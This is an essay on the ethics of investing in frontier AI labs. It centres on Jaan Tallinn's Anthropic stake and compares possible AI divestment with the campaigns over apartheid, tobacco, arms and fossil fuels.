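Jaan Tallinn, the Skype engineer, has tried to justify investing in AI labs to make them safer. He was at first sceptical that AI was dangerous. According to Semafor, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn that AI could destroy humanity, changed Tallinn's mind during a four-hour meeting in March 2009.

Tallinn became an early backer and board member of DeepMind, a London lab that Google bought in 2014. He eventually put more than $100 million into over 100 start-ups. He said his philosophy was "to displace money that doesn't care". According to CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo*, he has also said that he invests in AI companies simply so he can be there and talk to people.

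In 2021 Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, of $124 million, although he worried that another lab would mean "proliferation" and speed up development. Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025) puts the company's value in that round at $623 million, while NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity* puts it at $461 million. One invited investor remembers a much higher value, $1 billion. The two lower figures imply that the round's investors together got between a sixth and a little over a quarter of the company.

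Tallinn refused a seat on the board. In Manifold's podcast *AI Billionaire on Existential Risk*, recorded in April 2026, he said a seat would have been a conflict of interest and interfered with his work for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit he co-founded that campaigns for limits on AI. He argued instead for giving a seat to Luke Muehlhauser, a safety researcher he trusted.

In April 2023 Tallinn told Semafor that his strategy, which he called "Plan A," had failed. The Future of Life Institute had published an open letter asking labs to pause new research for six months, and Anthropic hadn't signed it. Its co-founder Jack Clark said the company has a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn complained that people who were worried in private avoided acting in public. He still considered Anthropic the most careful of the labs, but he wasn't sure that it, or anyone, should be building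 such systems.

In an online exchange in 2025, he defended investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He argued that well-known founders raise money easily, so venture capitalists would probably have funded Anthropic from the start. His giving also grows with his wealth, and the world needs it more if AI progresses quickly. Since AI shares are likely to do best when progress is fast, his investment works rather like the illustrator's hedge, except that the payout is meant to benefit everyone. He added that a world in which he had refused to invest didn't seem obviously better to him, though he accepted that the difference might not have shown yet.

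By 2026 he claimed to have very little influence. He told Manifold that each stakeholder had less of a voice as Anthropic grew, and that he had no direct part in the decision to delay releasing Mythos. He doesn't think he can make a company do something it doesn't want to do. He now puts more effort into building public demand for regulation.

CzechCrunch reports that Forbes estimates he invested about $60 million in Anthropic, some of it in a 2022 round, and still owns 1.15% of the company. At the offer price, that stake was worth $15.6 billion, about 260 times what he paid.

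### Could his donations justify it?

Tallinn's strongest argument is the amount of money he could give away. He told Manifold that the world spends roughly $1 trillion a year on building AI and less than $1 billion on making it safe. At that rate, his stake, before tax, could pay for all of that safety work for more than 15 years. He could hardly have raised as much in a less tainted way, since very few investments grow 260-fold.

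But the money may come too late. CzechCrunch reports that the investor has given about $150 million so far, roughly 1% of what the stake is worth. The listing imposed a lock-up, which bars earlier shareholders, including him, from selling for several months. In the 2025 exchange he admitted that his policy doesn't work well if the dangerous period is very close, because he can't spend the money until he can sell the shares. He thinks that period is probably years rather than decades away.

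The money might also do harm. "Sign uncertainties are everywhere," he told Manifold, meaning that being sure of having an effect is much easier than knowing whether the effect is good. Much of the technical research meant to make AI safer has also helped make it more powerful. An investor who gives billions to such research could add to the danger twice, first by investing in the lab and then by donating. Paying for better security or for campaigns to regulate AI avoids some of this problem, though campaigns can backfire too.

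It is also unclear whether the donations were a reason to invest in 2021. NDTV Profit reports that people familiar with the investment told CNBC that Tallinn didn't expect it to be profitable. If that is right, he can't have been counting on billions to give away. A small chance of an enormous return could still have been a good reason to invest, but the investment has to be justified by what he could expect at the time, not by how well it turned out.

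### Endorsement and silence

Tallinn partly accepts the criticism that early money from people worried about AI helped Anthropic to recruit. He says the risk of signalling approval made him hesitate at the time, and that Anthropic's ability to point to investors who shared its founders' concerns may have helped with early hiring, though he isn't sure. This is a serious drawback, because a talented engineer may have been harder to replace than the money.

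One critic thought safety advocates should have coordinated to stop another such company from getting started, but conceded that this would have alienated the founders and left the advocates with no influence over Anthropic. By Tallinn's account, though, the advocates had little influence anyway.

Tallinn's record is evidence against the worry that a lab's shareholders stop criticising it. The Future of Life Institute called for a pause two years after he invested, and in 2025 it published a statement opposing a rush to superintelligence without broad support from scientists and the public. However, he was rich before he invested and had turned down the board seat. Someone with most of her savings in one lab might find it harder to criticise that lab. Tallinn himself quotes Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to explain something to a person whose job depends on not understanding it,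 which could apply to shareholders as well as employees.

### Replaceable money and influence

Tallinn argues in his defence that others would have paid for Anthropic anyway, and also that his money bought him influence. These claims seem to conflict. If others would have paid, his money made little difference, and it is hard to see how it could have bought him any influence.

The claim that others would have invested anyway and the claim that Tallinn's money displaced careless money can both be true. If the founders could choose among investors, his money changed who owned the shares but not how much the lab had to spend. Tallinn thinks the founders didn't want venture capitalists' desire for profit to play a big part in their early strategy, which suggests that they cared who invested. The claim that others would have invested also supports his plan to donate his profits, since they would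 otherwise have gone to someone less likely to spend them on safety.

But combining the claims limits Tallinn's defense. An investor the founders can easily replace can't gain influence by threatening to withhold money, so she has to rely on persuasion or whatever votes she has. And if it mattered to the founders that the investor was Tallinn, it probably mattered to engineers too, so he has to count the effect of his endorsement as well as his influence. A venture capitalist he displaced from Anthropic's round could also have backed a more reckless company instead.

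He also can't be certain that others would have paid. Suppose that if they would have, his presence made the lab slightly safer, which we can score as 5 units of good. If they wouldn't have, he helped to create a lab that speeds up the race and does 50 units of harm, even after allowing for his influence. If he was 80% sure that others would pay, the expected result was:

(0.8 × 5) − (0.2 × 50) = −6

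At 95% it would be:

(0.95 × 5) − (0.05 × 50) = 2.25

With these invented figures, investing does more good than harm only if Tallinn was more than about 91% sure that Anthropic could have raised the money without him. Anj Midha's account that 21 of 22 venture firms turned Anthropic down suggests that the founders had trouble raising money. But one of Tallinn's critics came to accept that they could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars without him.

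Someone who thinks Anthropic has made the whole industry more careful would be glad it exists. To them, Jaan Tallinn's investment in Anthropic looks best if nobody else would have funded the lab, because he could then take credit for it. His actual defence, that Anthropic would have existed anyway, makes more sense if he fears that the lab does harm.

On balance, the argument from influence is weak, mostly because Tallinn himself has said he has little. The argument from donations is better, but it depends on money he hasn't yet given. Neither argument is much use to someone who buys a hundred shares at the listing and says she wants to make Anthropic safer. The founders can outvote her, and if she wants to pay for safety research, she could donate the money now.

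### What a justified investor still owes

An aid organisation that is right to bargain with a militia shouldn't hide the bargain, and an investor should be equally candid. One critic suggested to Tallinn that he publish his concerns about a company before investing in it. Engineers considering a job there would then know what to watch for, and executives would find it harder to ignore the problems. Tallinn has often acknowledged that his investments contradict his warnings. But when Anthropic listed, he declined to comment on his stake, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Estoński miliarder przewidział potęgę Anthropic*. His silence about the stake matters because he still comments on the company. In April 2026 he praised the Mythos delay as the first serious sign that labs might restrain themselves. He may be right, but listeners could judge his praise better if they knew how much of Anthropic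 he owned.

An investor who was right to invest may also owe amends. If an aid organisation helps to feed a militia that later attacks a village, the organisation has a special reason to help the survivors, even if it was right to stay. Similarly, an investor has a special reason to help people who are injured or endangered by a lab she funds, whether or not she has made a profit.

If investing was right only because the proceeds would pay for safety work, the investor has to give them away or lose her justification. Tallinn hadn't announced any plans for his new fortune when CzechCrunch reported on it. An investor who relies on this argument could sign a binding pledge before she invests, while she still doesn't know how much it will cost her.

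She should also decide in advance what would make her withdraw, because it is easy to keep finding reasons to stay. When the French section of Médecins Sans Frontières left the camps, it gave up access to people who needed its help. A shareholder who sells gives up less, but selling takes no money back from the lab. Withdrawing therefore has to include refusing to join the next funding round and explaining why.

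She can also use her votes while they still count. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that in September 2026 Anthropic asked shareholders to approve the special shares that give the founders control of most decisions. Investors who had bought shares to gain influence had a chance to ask for safety commitments in return for their votes. Tallinn can't sell until the lock-up ends, but the lock-up doesn't stop him from criticising the company.

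## What divestment from apartheid, tobacco, arms and fossil fuels shows

Since the 1970s, campaigners have urged universities, churches and pension funds to sell their shares in companies connected with apartheid, tobacco, weapons and fossil fuels. Divestment means selling an investment, or refusing to buy it, for moral or political reasons. Economists have tried to measure what these campaigns achieved, and their findings give us some idea of what a similar campaign against frontier AI labs could do.

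### Apartheid

Under apartheid, South Africa's white government denied the black majority the vote and segregated people by race. Campaigners argued that foreign companies helped the government by paying taxes and by selling it vehicles and computers. On this argument, a university that owned the companies' shares was complicit in the help they gave. Campaigners also objected to universities profiting from the labour of people who had no political rights. An AI lab's shareholders are one step closer to the alleged wrong than those universities were, because the lab itself is accused of committing it.

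Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister on the board of General Motors, proposed in 1977 that companies stay in South Africa if they desegregated their workplaces, paid people equally for equal work, and trained black workers for management. Many universities kept their shares in companies that signed these Sullivan Principles and sold their shares in those that didn't. This was a version of Lepora and Goodin's justified complicity, since the companies would keep contributing to a bad system while doing some good within it. Critics replied that desegregating workplaces left the apartheid laws in place. Sullivan came to agree, and he gave the South African government until May 1987 to dismantle apartheid. When it didn't, he called on American companies to leave.

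Hampshire College in Massachusetts sold its shares in 1977, and the University of California decided in 1986 to sell about $3 billion worth. By the end of the 1980s about 150 educational institutions had divested, according to NextBillion's *Does Divestment Work?*

Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999), in *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, studied whether the boycott of South Africa affected share prices. Part of their research was an event study, which compares how a share moved when news came out with how it would normally have moved, given the market's movement that day. If a share that usually follows the market falls 3% on a day when the market falls 1%, the news may account for the other 2%. According to TIAS's *South Africa boycott was not as (financially) effective as perceived* (2008), they examined ten political events between March 1985 and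 October 1986. Neither the pressure to divest nor companies' own withdrawals had much discernible effect on the companies' share prices or on South African markets.

They attributed this to the companies doing very little of their business in South Africa. If a company earns 1% of its profits there, leaving the country should reduce its value by only about 1%, which is hard to detect among ordinary price movements. We can therefore learn little from the study about what would happen to a company that relied heavily on the investors who were divesting.

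Ivo Welch, who co-wrote the study, said in a lecture reported by the Daily Bruin (2014) that even the American sanctions of 1986, which restricted trade and bank lending, seemed to have had "zero effect economically". A student activist in the audience replied that divestment is a political tool rather than an economic one.

Siming (2026) reaches a different result for Sweden. The 1973 election had left the Swedish parliament evenly split, and members drew lots to settle tied votes. On 30 May 1974 they did so on a proposal to ban Swedish companies from operating in South Africa and several other colonial or racist regimes. The ban lost, and the companies it would have affected made large gains on the stock market. The case is unusually informative because nobody could have predicted the draw. But if investors expected a ban to cut a company's value by 10% and gave it an even chance, the shares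 would already have been about 5% lower before the draw, so the jump afterwards would reflect only about half of the loss they expected from a ban.

The Swedish ban would have forced companies to leave, but a university that sells its shares only passes them to another owner. Lenders had more power than shareholders. In the summer of 1985, Chase Manhattan stopped renewing its short-term loans to South African borrowers, and other banks followed. The rand fell sharply, and the government suspended repayments on much of the country's foreign debt. Chase was probably more worried about losing its money than about complicity, although campaigners had been pressing the banks for years.

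### Tobacco

Harvard sold its tobacco shares in 1990. Its president, Derek Bok, explained that the university didn't want to be associated, as a shareholder, with companies whose products create a substantial and unjustified risk of harm. He objected to the association and didn't claim that Harvard's money helped anyone sell cigarettes. His reason would apply equally to a frontier lab if the danger it creates is substantial and unjustified. But by 1990 nobody could seriously dispute that smoking killed people, whereas the danger from AI is still disputed.

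Johns Hopkins sold its tobacco shares soon afterwards because they conflicted with its work of preventing and treating disease. This is closer to an argument from integrity, which gives a cancer hospital a reason to avoid tobacco shares that a law firm doesn't have.

CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, had a more financial reason for selling its tobacco shares. It decided to sell in 2000, when lawsuits threatened to ruin the cigarette companies. The companies survived and their shares did very well. By 2016, consultants estimated that staying out had cost the fund about $3 billion, but its board voted to stay out and extended the policy to money invested by outside managers. Public employers bore most of that cost, as they would in New York if the city's trustees excluded Anthropic and its shares then rose sharply.

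The economists Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk found that American pension funds and universities held fewer shares in tobacco, alcohol and gambling companies than other investors did. These shares returned roughly three percentage points a year more than comparable ones. This could be because unpopular shares are cheap. Suppose a company pays out $10 billion a year indefinitely. The company is worth $125 billion if investors want a return of 8%, but about $111 billion if they want 9%. Anyone willing to buy at the lower price gets a better return. Other economists attribute most of the difference to how profitable such companies are, and some of it may be compensation for the risk of lawsuits.

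A low share price does little harm to a cigarette company, which rarely needs to sell new shares and can buy back its own more cheaply, but it would hurt an AI lab that has to keep raising money. Taxes, advertising bans and smoke-free laws are much more likely than divestment to have caused the decline in smoking in rich countries.

### Arms and Norway's state fund

Norway saves much of its income from oil and gas in a state fund, now worth about $2.3 trillion. In 2003 a government committee chaired by the law professor Hans Petter Graver proposed ethical rules for it. The Graver report gave the fund a duty to earn a good return, so that future generations share in the oil wealth, and a duty to respect the basic rights of people affected by the companies it invests in.

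The second duty rested on complicity. The committee thought the fund could be complicit if it invested in a company likely to commit serious wrongs. It gave three reasons: the fund invests to profit from the company, the investment creates a lasting connection between them, and the fund is free not to invest. None of these reasons requires the fund's money to make a difference, so they apply even when the fund buys its shares from other investors, as it usually does. Sandbu would object that profiting from a company doesn't make anyone responsible for it, and Kutz would ask whether the fund intends to take part in what the company does.

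Under the rules that followed in 2004, the fund could exclude a company if there was an unacceptable risk that the company would contribute to serious wrongs. The aim was to avoid taking part in future wrongs rather than to punish past ones.

Some exclusions depended on what a company made. Forbes Croatia's *Norveška suspendirala preporuke o prodaji etički sporne imovine* explains that the fund couldn't own Airbus, Boeing or Lockheed Martin because they made components for nuclear weapons. The fund could own the German arms maker Rheinmetall, which had no part in making nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, cluster munitions or anti-personnel mines.

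Other exclusions depended on how a company behaved. The Council on Ethics, an independent body, investigated companies and made recommendations to the central bank, which usually followed them. In August 2025 the fund sold its shares in Caterpillar because the Israeli army was using the company's bulldozers to demolish buildings in Gaza. It also sold its shares in five Israeli banks.

The exclusions probably did little financial damage to companies whose main customers are governments. Textron, the last American maker of cluster bombs, stopped making them in 2016. Norway's wealth fund had excluded it years earlier, but Textron blamed falling orders. The US government had recently blocked sales to Saudi Arabia. The fund's published reasons for excluding companies may have mattered more than its sale of their shares. MyJoyOnline's *Norway's wealth fund set to overhaul ethical rules after US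 scrutiny* describes the reports of the fund's ethics council, based on months or years of investigation, as a unique source of information for other investors.

The US government protested against the Caterpillar decision, and in November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended ethical divestment while a new committee reviewed the rules. The Norwegian government denied that it was afraid of offending the United States, where more than half of the fund's money is invested. Another reason, IPE reported, was that the old rules might have forced the fund to sell some of its largest technology holdings. According to a report published by LO, Norway's largest trade union confederation, the suspension is the biggest change to the fund's ethical rules since 2004.

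The council can no longer recommend exclusions. It now sends risk assessments to the fund's manager and doesn't publish them, according to the Council on Ethics' *The Council's activities, 2015–2025*. The fund had made no new ethical divestments under this system when the review committee reported in October 2026.

The committee, led by the economist Svein Gjedrem, proposed keeping the ban on nuclear weapons makers but exempting companies based in nuclear-armed states allied with Norway, according to Realtid's *Norska oljefonden kan få investera i kärnvapen efter förslag om regeländring*. This could let the fund invest again in Boeing, Lockheed Martin and BAE Systems. The committee would also let the fund invest in companies that make weapons Norway needs for its own defence. The Norwegian Red Cross called investing in nuclear weapons makers a serious ethical departure. The finance ministry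 plans to present new rules in spring 2027, and parliament should vote in the middle of that year. The temporary rules apply until then.

Supporters of change had accused Norway of hypocrisy for buying F-35 fighter jets from Lockheed Martin while refusing to own its shares. They had a fair point about contribution, since buying jets helps the company far more than buying its shares from another investor. But a country may need fighter jets to defend itself, and it doesn't need any particular company's shares.

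Some universities have rejected similar requests for other reasons. In June 2026 a committee at Smith College in Massachusetts turned down a proposal to sell shares in companies supplying weapons to Israel, according to the Common Dreams opinion article *If Opposing Genocide Does Not Align With Smith's Mission, Values, or Priorities*. The committee said the concern was "not directly aligned with the college's core mission", although Smith had divested over apartheid in 1985–86. On the Graver report's reasoning, the college's mission is irrelevant, because an investor can be complicit in a wrong unrelated to its purpose.

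### Fossil fuels

The campaign against fossil fuels began in earnest around 2012. Stand.earth's *Global Fossil Fuel Divestment Commitments Database* lists 1,731 institutions that have made commitments, with combined assets of about $40.76 trillion. That figure is the approximate value of the institutions, and the shares they sold are worth far less. On 17 November 2026, another 33 faith institutions, including the World Council of Churches, announced that they were divesting (Episcopal News Service, *As COP31 meets, faith institutions announce fossil fuel divestment commitments*, 2026).

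The philosopher Jeremy Moss defends divestment mainly on the grounds that investors contribute to the harm that fossil fuel companies do. Alex Lenferna makes a similar argument but adds that investors have a duty to help bring about a fair transition to clean energy, and so should put the money they withdraw into alternatives. The argument from this duty holds even if selling shares doesn't affect the oil companies, because the new investment could still help. It is harder to apply to AI, because an investor who leaves an oil company can fund a solar farm that replaces some of its oil, but there is no safe substitute for a frontier lab to fund. She could fund safety research, but that wouldn't give the lab's customers an alternative.

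In a 2013 Oxford study, Atif Ansar, Ben Caldecott and James Tilbury expected fossil fuel divestment to have little direct financial effect, because university endowments and public pension funds held only a few per cent of their money in fossil fuel shares and other investors would buy what they sold. They expected stigma to matter more, since a company with a bad name may struggle to attract staff, win contracts or persuade politicians. They found that nearly every campaign they reviewed, including those over tobacco and apartheid, had been followed by laws restricting the companies involved. This doesn't prove that divestment caused the laws, because people who are angry enough about an industry to sell its shares usually lobby against it too.

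The economists Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen have estimated how much divestment raises a company's cost of capital, the return it must offer investors to obtain their money. The remaining investors have to hold more of the unpopular shares than they would like, and they want a slightly higher return for the extra risk. In a simplified form, if the shares are about as volatile as the market:

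extra return ≈ market risk premium × (1 − ρ²) × s × b ÷ (1 − b)

The market risk premium is the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe assets. The fraction of investors' money held by those who boycott the unpopular shares is b, the boycotted shares make up a fraction s of the market's value, and their correlation with the rest of the market is ρ. Berk and van Binsbergen conclude that the boycott's effect is too small to change companies' decisions.

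We can try this on a listed AI lab with invented figures. Suppose the risk premium is 5%, ρ² is 0.5, the lab makes up 3% of the market and a fifth of all investors' money refuses to own it:

5% × 0.5 × 0.03 × (0.2 ÷ 0.8) ≈ 0.019%

If investors had previously wanted a 9% return and expected the lab's payouts to grow by 6% a year, the lab's value would fall by about 0.6%. A share sale like Anthropic's, which raised $79.4 billion for the company, would have brought in roughly $500 million less. If the shares were twice as volatile as the market, the loss would be about four times as large, but still under 3%. The formula also assumes plenty of other investors are ready to buy, so it can't be used to estimate the effect on a start-up with only a handful of possible backers.

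Lending may be different. Another group of Oxford researchers found that the margin lenders charged coal mines rose by 54% between 2007–2010 and 2017–2020, while the margin for oil and gas companies stayed much the same. Daniel Green and Boris Vallée found that coal companies borrowed less after their banks adopted stricter lending policies. Coal also faced tighter regulation and competition from cheap gas and solar power, so we can't credit campaigners with all of the rise in margins. But companies that depend on a few banks seem easier to hurt than those with millions of possible shareholders.

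Hurting companies financially may also backfire. Samuel Hartzmark and Kelly Shue found that polluting companies tend to become dirtier when capital gets more expensive, perhaps because they can't afford to invest in cleaner equipment. A frontier lab short of money might similarly cut its safety testing or release a model early. But it would also have less to spend on training. A lab needs new computers to build more powerful models, whereas an oil company with less money can keep pumping from its existing wells.

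### Selling to someone worse

Critics of divestment say that it hands shares to people who care less. Teoh and colleagues suggest that divestment over South Africa moved shares from socially responsible owners to "more indifferent investors". If every investor who worries about AI sells, the labs will have only unconcerned shareholders left.

This objection is strong when the seller has real influence. Oliver Hart and two other economists argue that shareholders who care even a little about the public can often do more by voting than by selling, if enough of them vote. A large fund that meets a company's directors may give up valuable influence when it sells its shares.

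But Anthropic's founders can outvote its public shareholders, so an ordinary holder who sells gives up almost no influence, and a careless buyer who takes her place can't make the lab more reckless. An investor also tends to lose influence if the company knows she will never leave. Sullivan's demands were more credible once he had set a deadline.

Another problem with the objection is that it would have excused owning shares in a slave-trading company. An eighteenth-century shareholder could have said that a crueller person would buy his shares if he sold them. Most of us think he should have sold anyway, unless he was using his position to help the slaves. He isn't responsible for everything the next owner chooses to do, but if he could foresee that selling would make the slaves' lives worse, he would have to take that into account.

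### How AI differs from the four campaigns

| | Harm | Product | Main demand | Companies | Where to draw the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apartheid | Established | Mostly ordinary goods | End apartheid | Mostly listed | Business in South Africa |
| Tobacco | Established | Kills in normal use | Less smoking | Mostly listed | Making tobacco |
| Arms | Established for landmines, mostly feared for nuclear weapons | Made to kill or deter | Abolish certain weapons | Mostly listed | A list of weapons |
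| Fossil fuels | Established and growing | Useful but harmful | Phase them out | Listed and state-owned | Owning reserves, or revenue from coal |
| Frontier AI | Catastrophe only feared | Mostly useful | A pause, a partial ban or better safeguards | Listed and private | No agreed line |

Investors needn't wait for the feared AI catastrophe to happen before they act. Norway excluded companies that make nuclear weapons without waiting for a nuclear war, which makes nuclear weapons a better precedent for AI than tobacco. In both cases, people also dispute whether the danger is worth accepting. Norway's finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, asked the Gjedrem committee to consider whether nuclear weapons deter attacks, and Amodei similarly argues that democracies would be in danger if authoritarian governments led in AI. A rule for AI modelled on the committee's exemption for allies would accept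 American labs and exclude Chinese ones, however careful each was.

Chatbots help people write letters and find faults in software, whereas nuclear warheads serve only to threaten or destroy. An investor who condemns AI therefore has to say which part of it she objects to, though she could condemn cigarettes outright. AI is most like fossil fuels in this respect, because they also bring large benefits to their users. But oil does damage whenever customers burn it, while a lab might sell useful software for decades without causing a catastrophe.

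Campaigners' demands matter because they set the conditions under which investors may return. Companies could return to South Africa once apartheid had ended, but a tobacco company could meet campaigners' demands only by ceasing to sell tobacco. Many critics of AI want something in between, such as outside testing before release or a halt to training more powerful models. A fund that sold its shares in a lab could make meeting those demands its condition for buying them again. No reform by the lab could satisfy a demand to abolish frontier AI altogether.

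Investors can sell shares in a listed lab at once, but not shares in OpenAI, which is still private. Randall (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* that Sam Altman called a listing "ill-advised" in September 2026. Many universities invest in private companies through funds they don't control, which TRT World's *Why the student push to get schools to disclose, divest* identifies as a serious obstacle to divestment. But a private lab can also be more vulnerable to investor pressure, because it has to persuade particular investors to give it new money.

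The hardest part of applying these precedents to AI is deciding which companies to exclude. Norway's sovereign wealth fund can exclude a company that earns 30% or more of its revenue from coal used for power and heating. A similar rule about revenue from AI models would exclude Anthropic but not Google, which builds frontier models but earns most of its money from advertising. A rule that covered every company helping to build frontier AI would exclude Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, which make up a large part of most pension funds. Stoltenberg told Reuters that ten companies, mostly American technology giants, account for more than 20% of the value of the shares in Norway's fund. He has also said it is getting harder to determine what counts as a contribution to serious wrongdoing, according to the Norwegian government's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament’s Decision Regarding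 the Ethical Framework*.

Norway's experience suggests that rules that threaten such large holdings may not survive. A narrower rule about conduct would be easier to defend. For example, a fund could refuse to buy new shares from, or lend to, any developer that won't let outsiders test its most powerful models before release. Google would have to meet the same standard as Anthropic. The fund would need someone able to judge whether the tests were serious, as the Council on Ethics used to judge companies' conduct for Norway.

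### Has anyone divested from AI labs?

By late November 2026, no fund, church or university appeared to have sold its stakes in AI developers or excluded them because of catastrophic risk, though one may have done so without announcing it. Individuals such as Wei Dai had refused to invest. There also seemed to be no organised campaign for such divestment. New York City's comptroller had asked Anthropic to delay its listing, but hadn't called on investors to boycott the shares.

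Campaigners have mostly addressed labs and governments rather than investors. More than 300 people marched through London in February 2026 to demand that chief executives publicly support a pause, according to PauseAI (2026). Pull the Plug, which also helped organise the march, wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI should develop, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. Students at American universities have campaigned against their institutions' use of AI. At Transylvania University in Kentucky, a third of students signed a petition against buying AI tools, according to Omni's *Motståndsrörelsen mot AI växer på USA:s universitet*.

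Anthropic's listing gave campaigners an occasion to talk about investors. Shortly beforehand, Nobel and Turing prize winners signed a statement calling the company unsafe (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). A well-known advocate of faster AI development, who goes by Beff Jezos online, also signed it, so the signatories almost certainly did not share a single view of the danger. On the day of the listing, about a hundred people protested outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco, according to Digital Journal's *'We don’t want to die'* (2026).

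Jacob Coxon, one of the protesters, was a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September. He wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more powerful successors. "It literally doesn't matter whether they invest," he said of Anthropic's new shareholders, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*. He is probably right about small buyers, though not about the technology companies that promised OpenAI most of the money in its March funding round.

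Another protest, outside the Nasdaq exchange in New York, did concern investors, but as possible victims. According to Planet Over Profit's *STOP THE TECH OLIGARCHS*, the organisers warned that retirement funds would have to buy Anthropic's shares and would lose money when the AI bubble burst.

The US Catholic bishops came closest to an exclusion. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic listed, they voted 217 to none, with one abstention, for new investment guidelines. Their conference will refuse to invest in companies that develop AI technologies "that fail to safeguard the dignity of the human person", according to The Dialog's *U.S. bishops update investment guidelines to address AI, cryptocurrency, private prisons*. Angelus News' *Young adults, AI, migrants, racial justice and updated pro-life plan* reports that a bishop acknowledged at the same meeting that some of his colleagues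 feared AI as an existential threat. But the rule is about dignity, so it could exclude a company whose software helps to deport people and still allow investment in a lab that is careful about everything except catastrophic risk.

The guidelines are voluntary for other Catholic organisations, some of which invest heavily in AI. At least six Catholic-branded funds own shares in Palantir, which sells AI software for military targeting, according to *Catholic funds hold millions in military AI firms* (Pan, 2026). The Catholic asset manager CBIS prefers to use its influence as an investor to make AI more humane, as it explains in *AI and the Catholic Investor's Responsibility*. The bishops' guidelines also allow this approach. Archbishop Shelton Fabre, who presented them, said shareholders should encourage companies to behave morally but "might reach that place where you have to disinvest",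 as Sullivan did after ten years.
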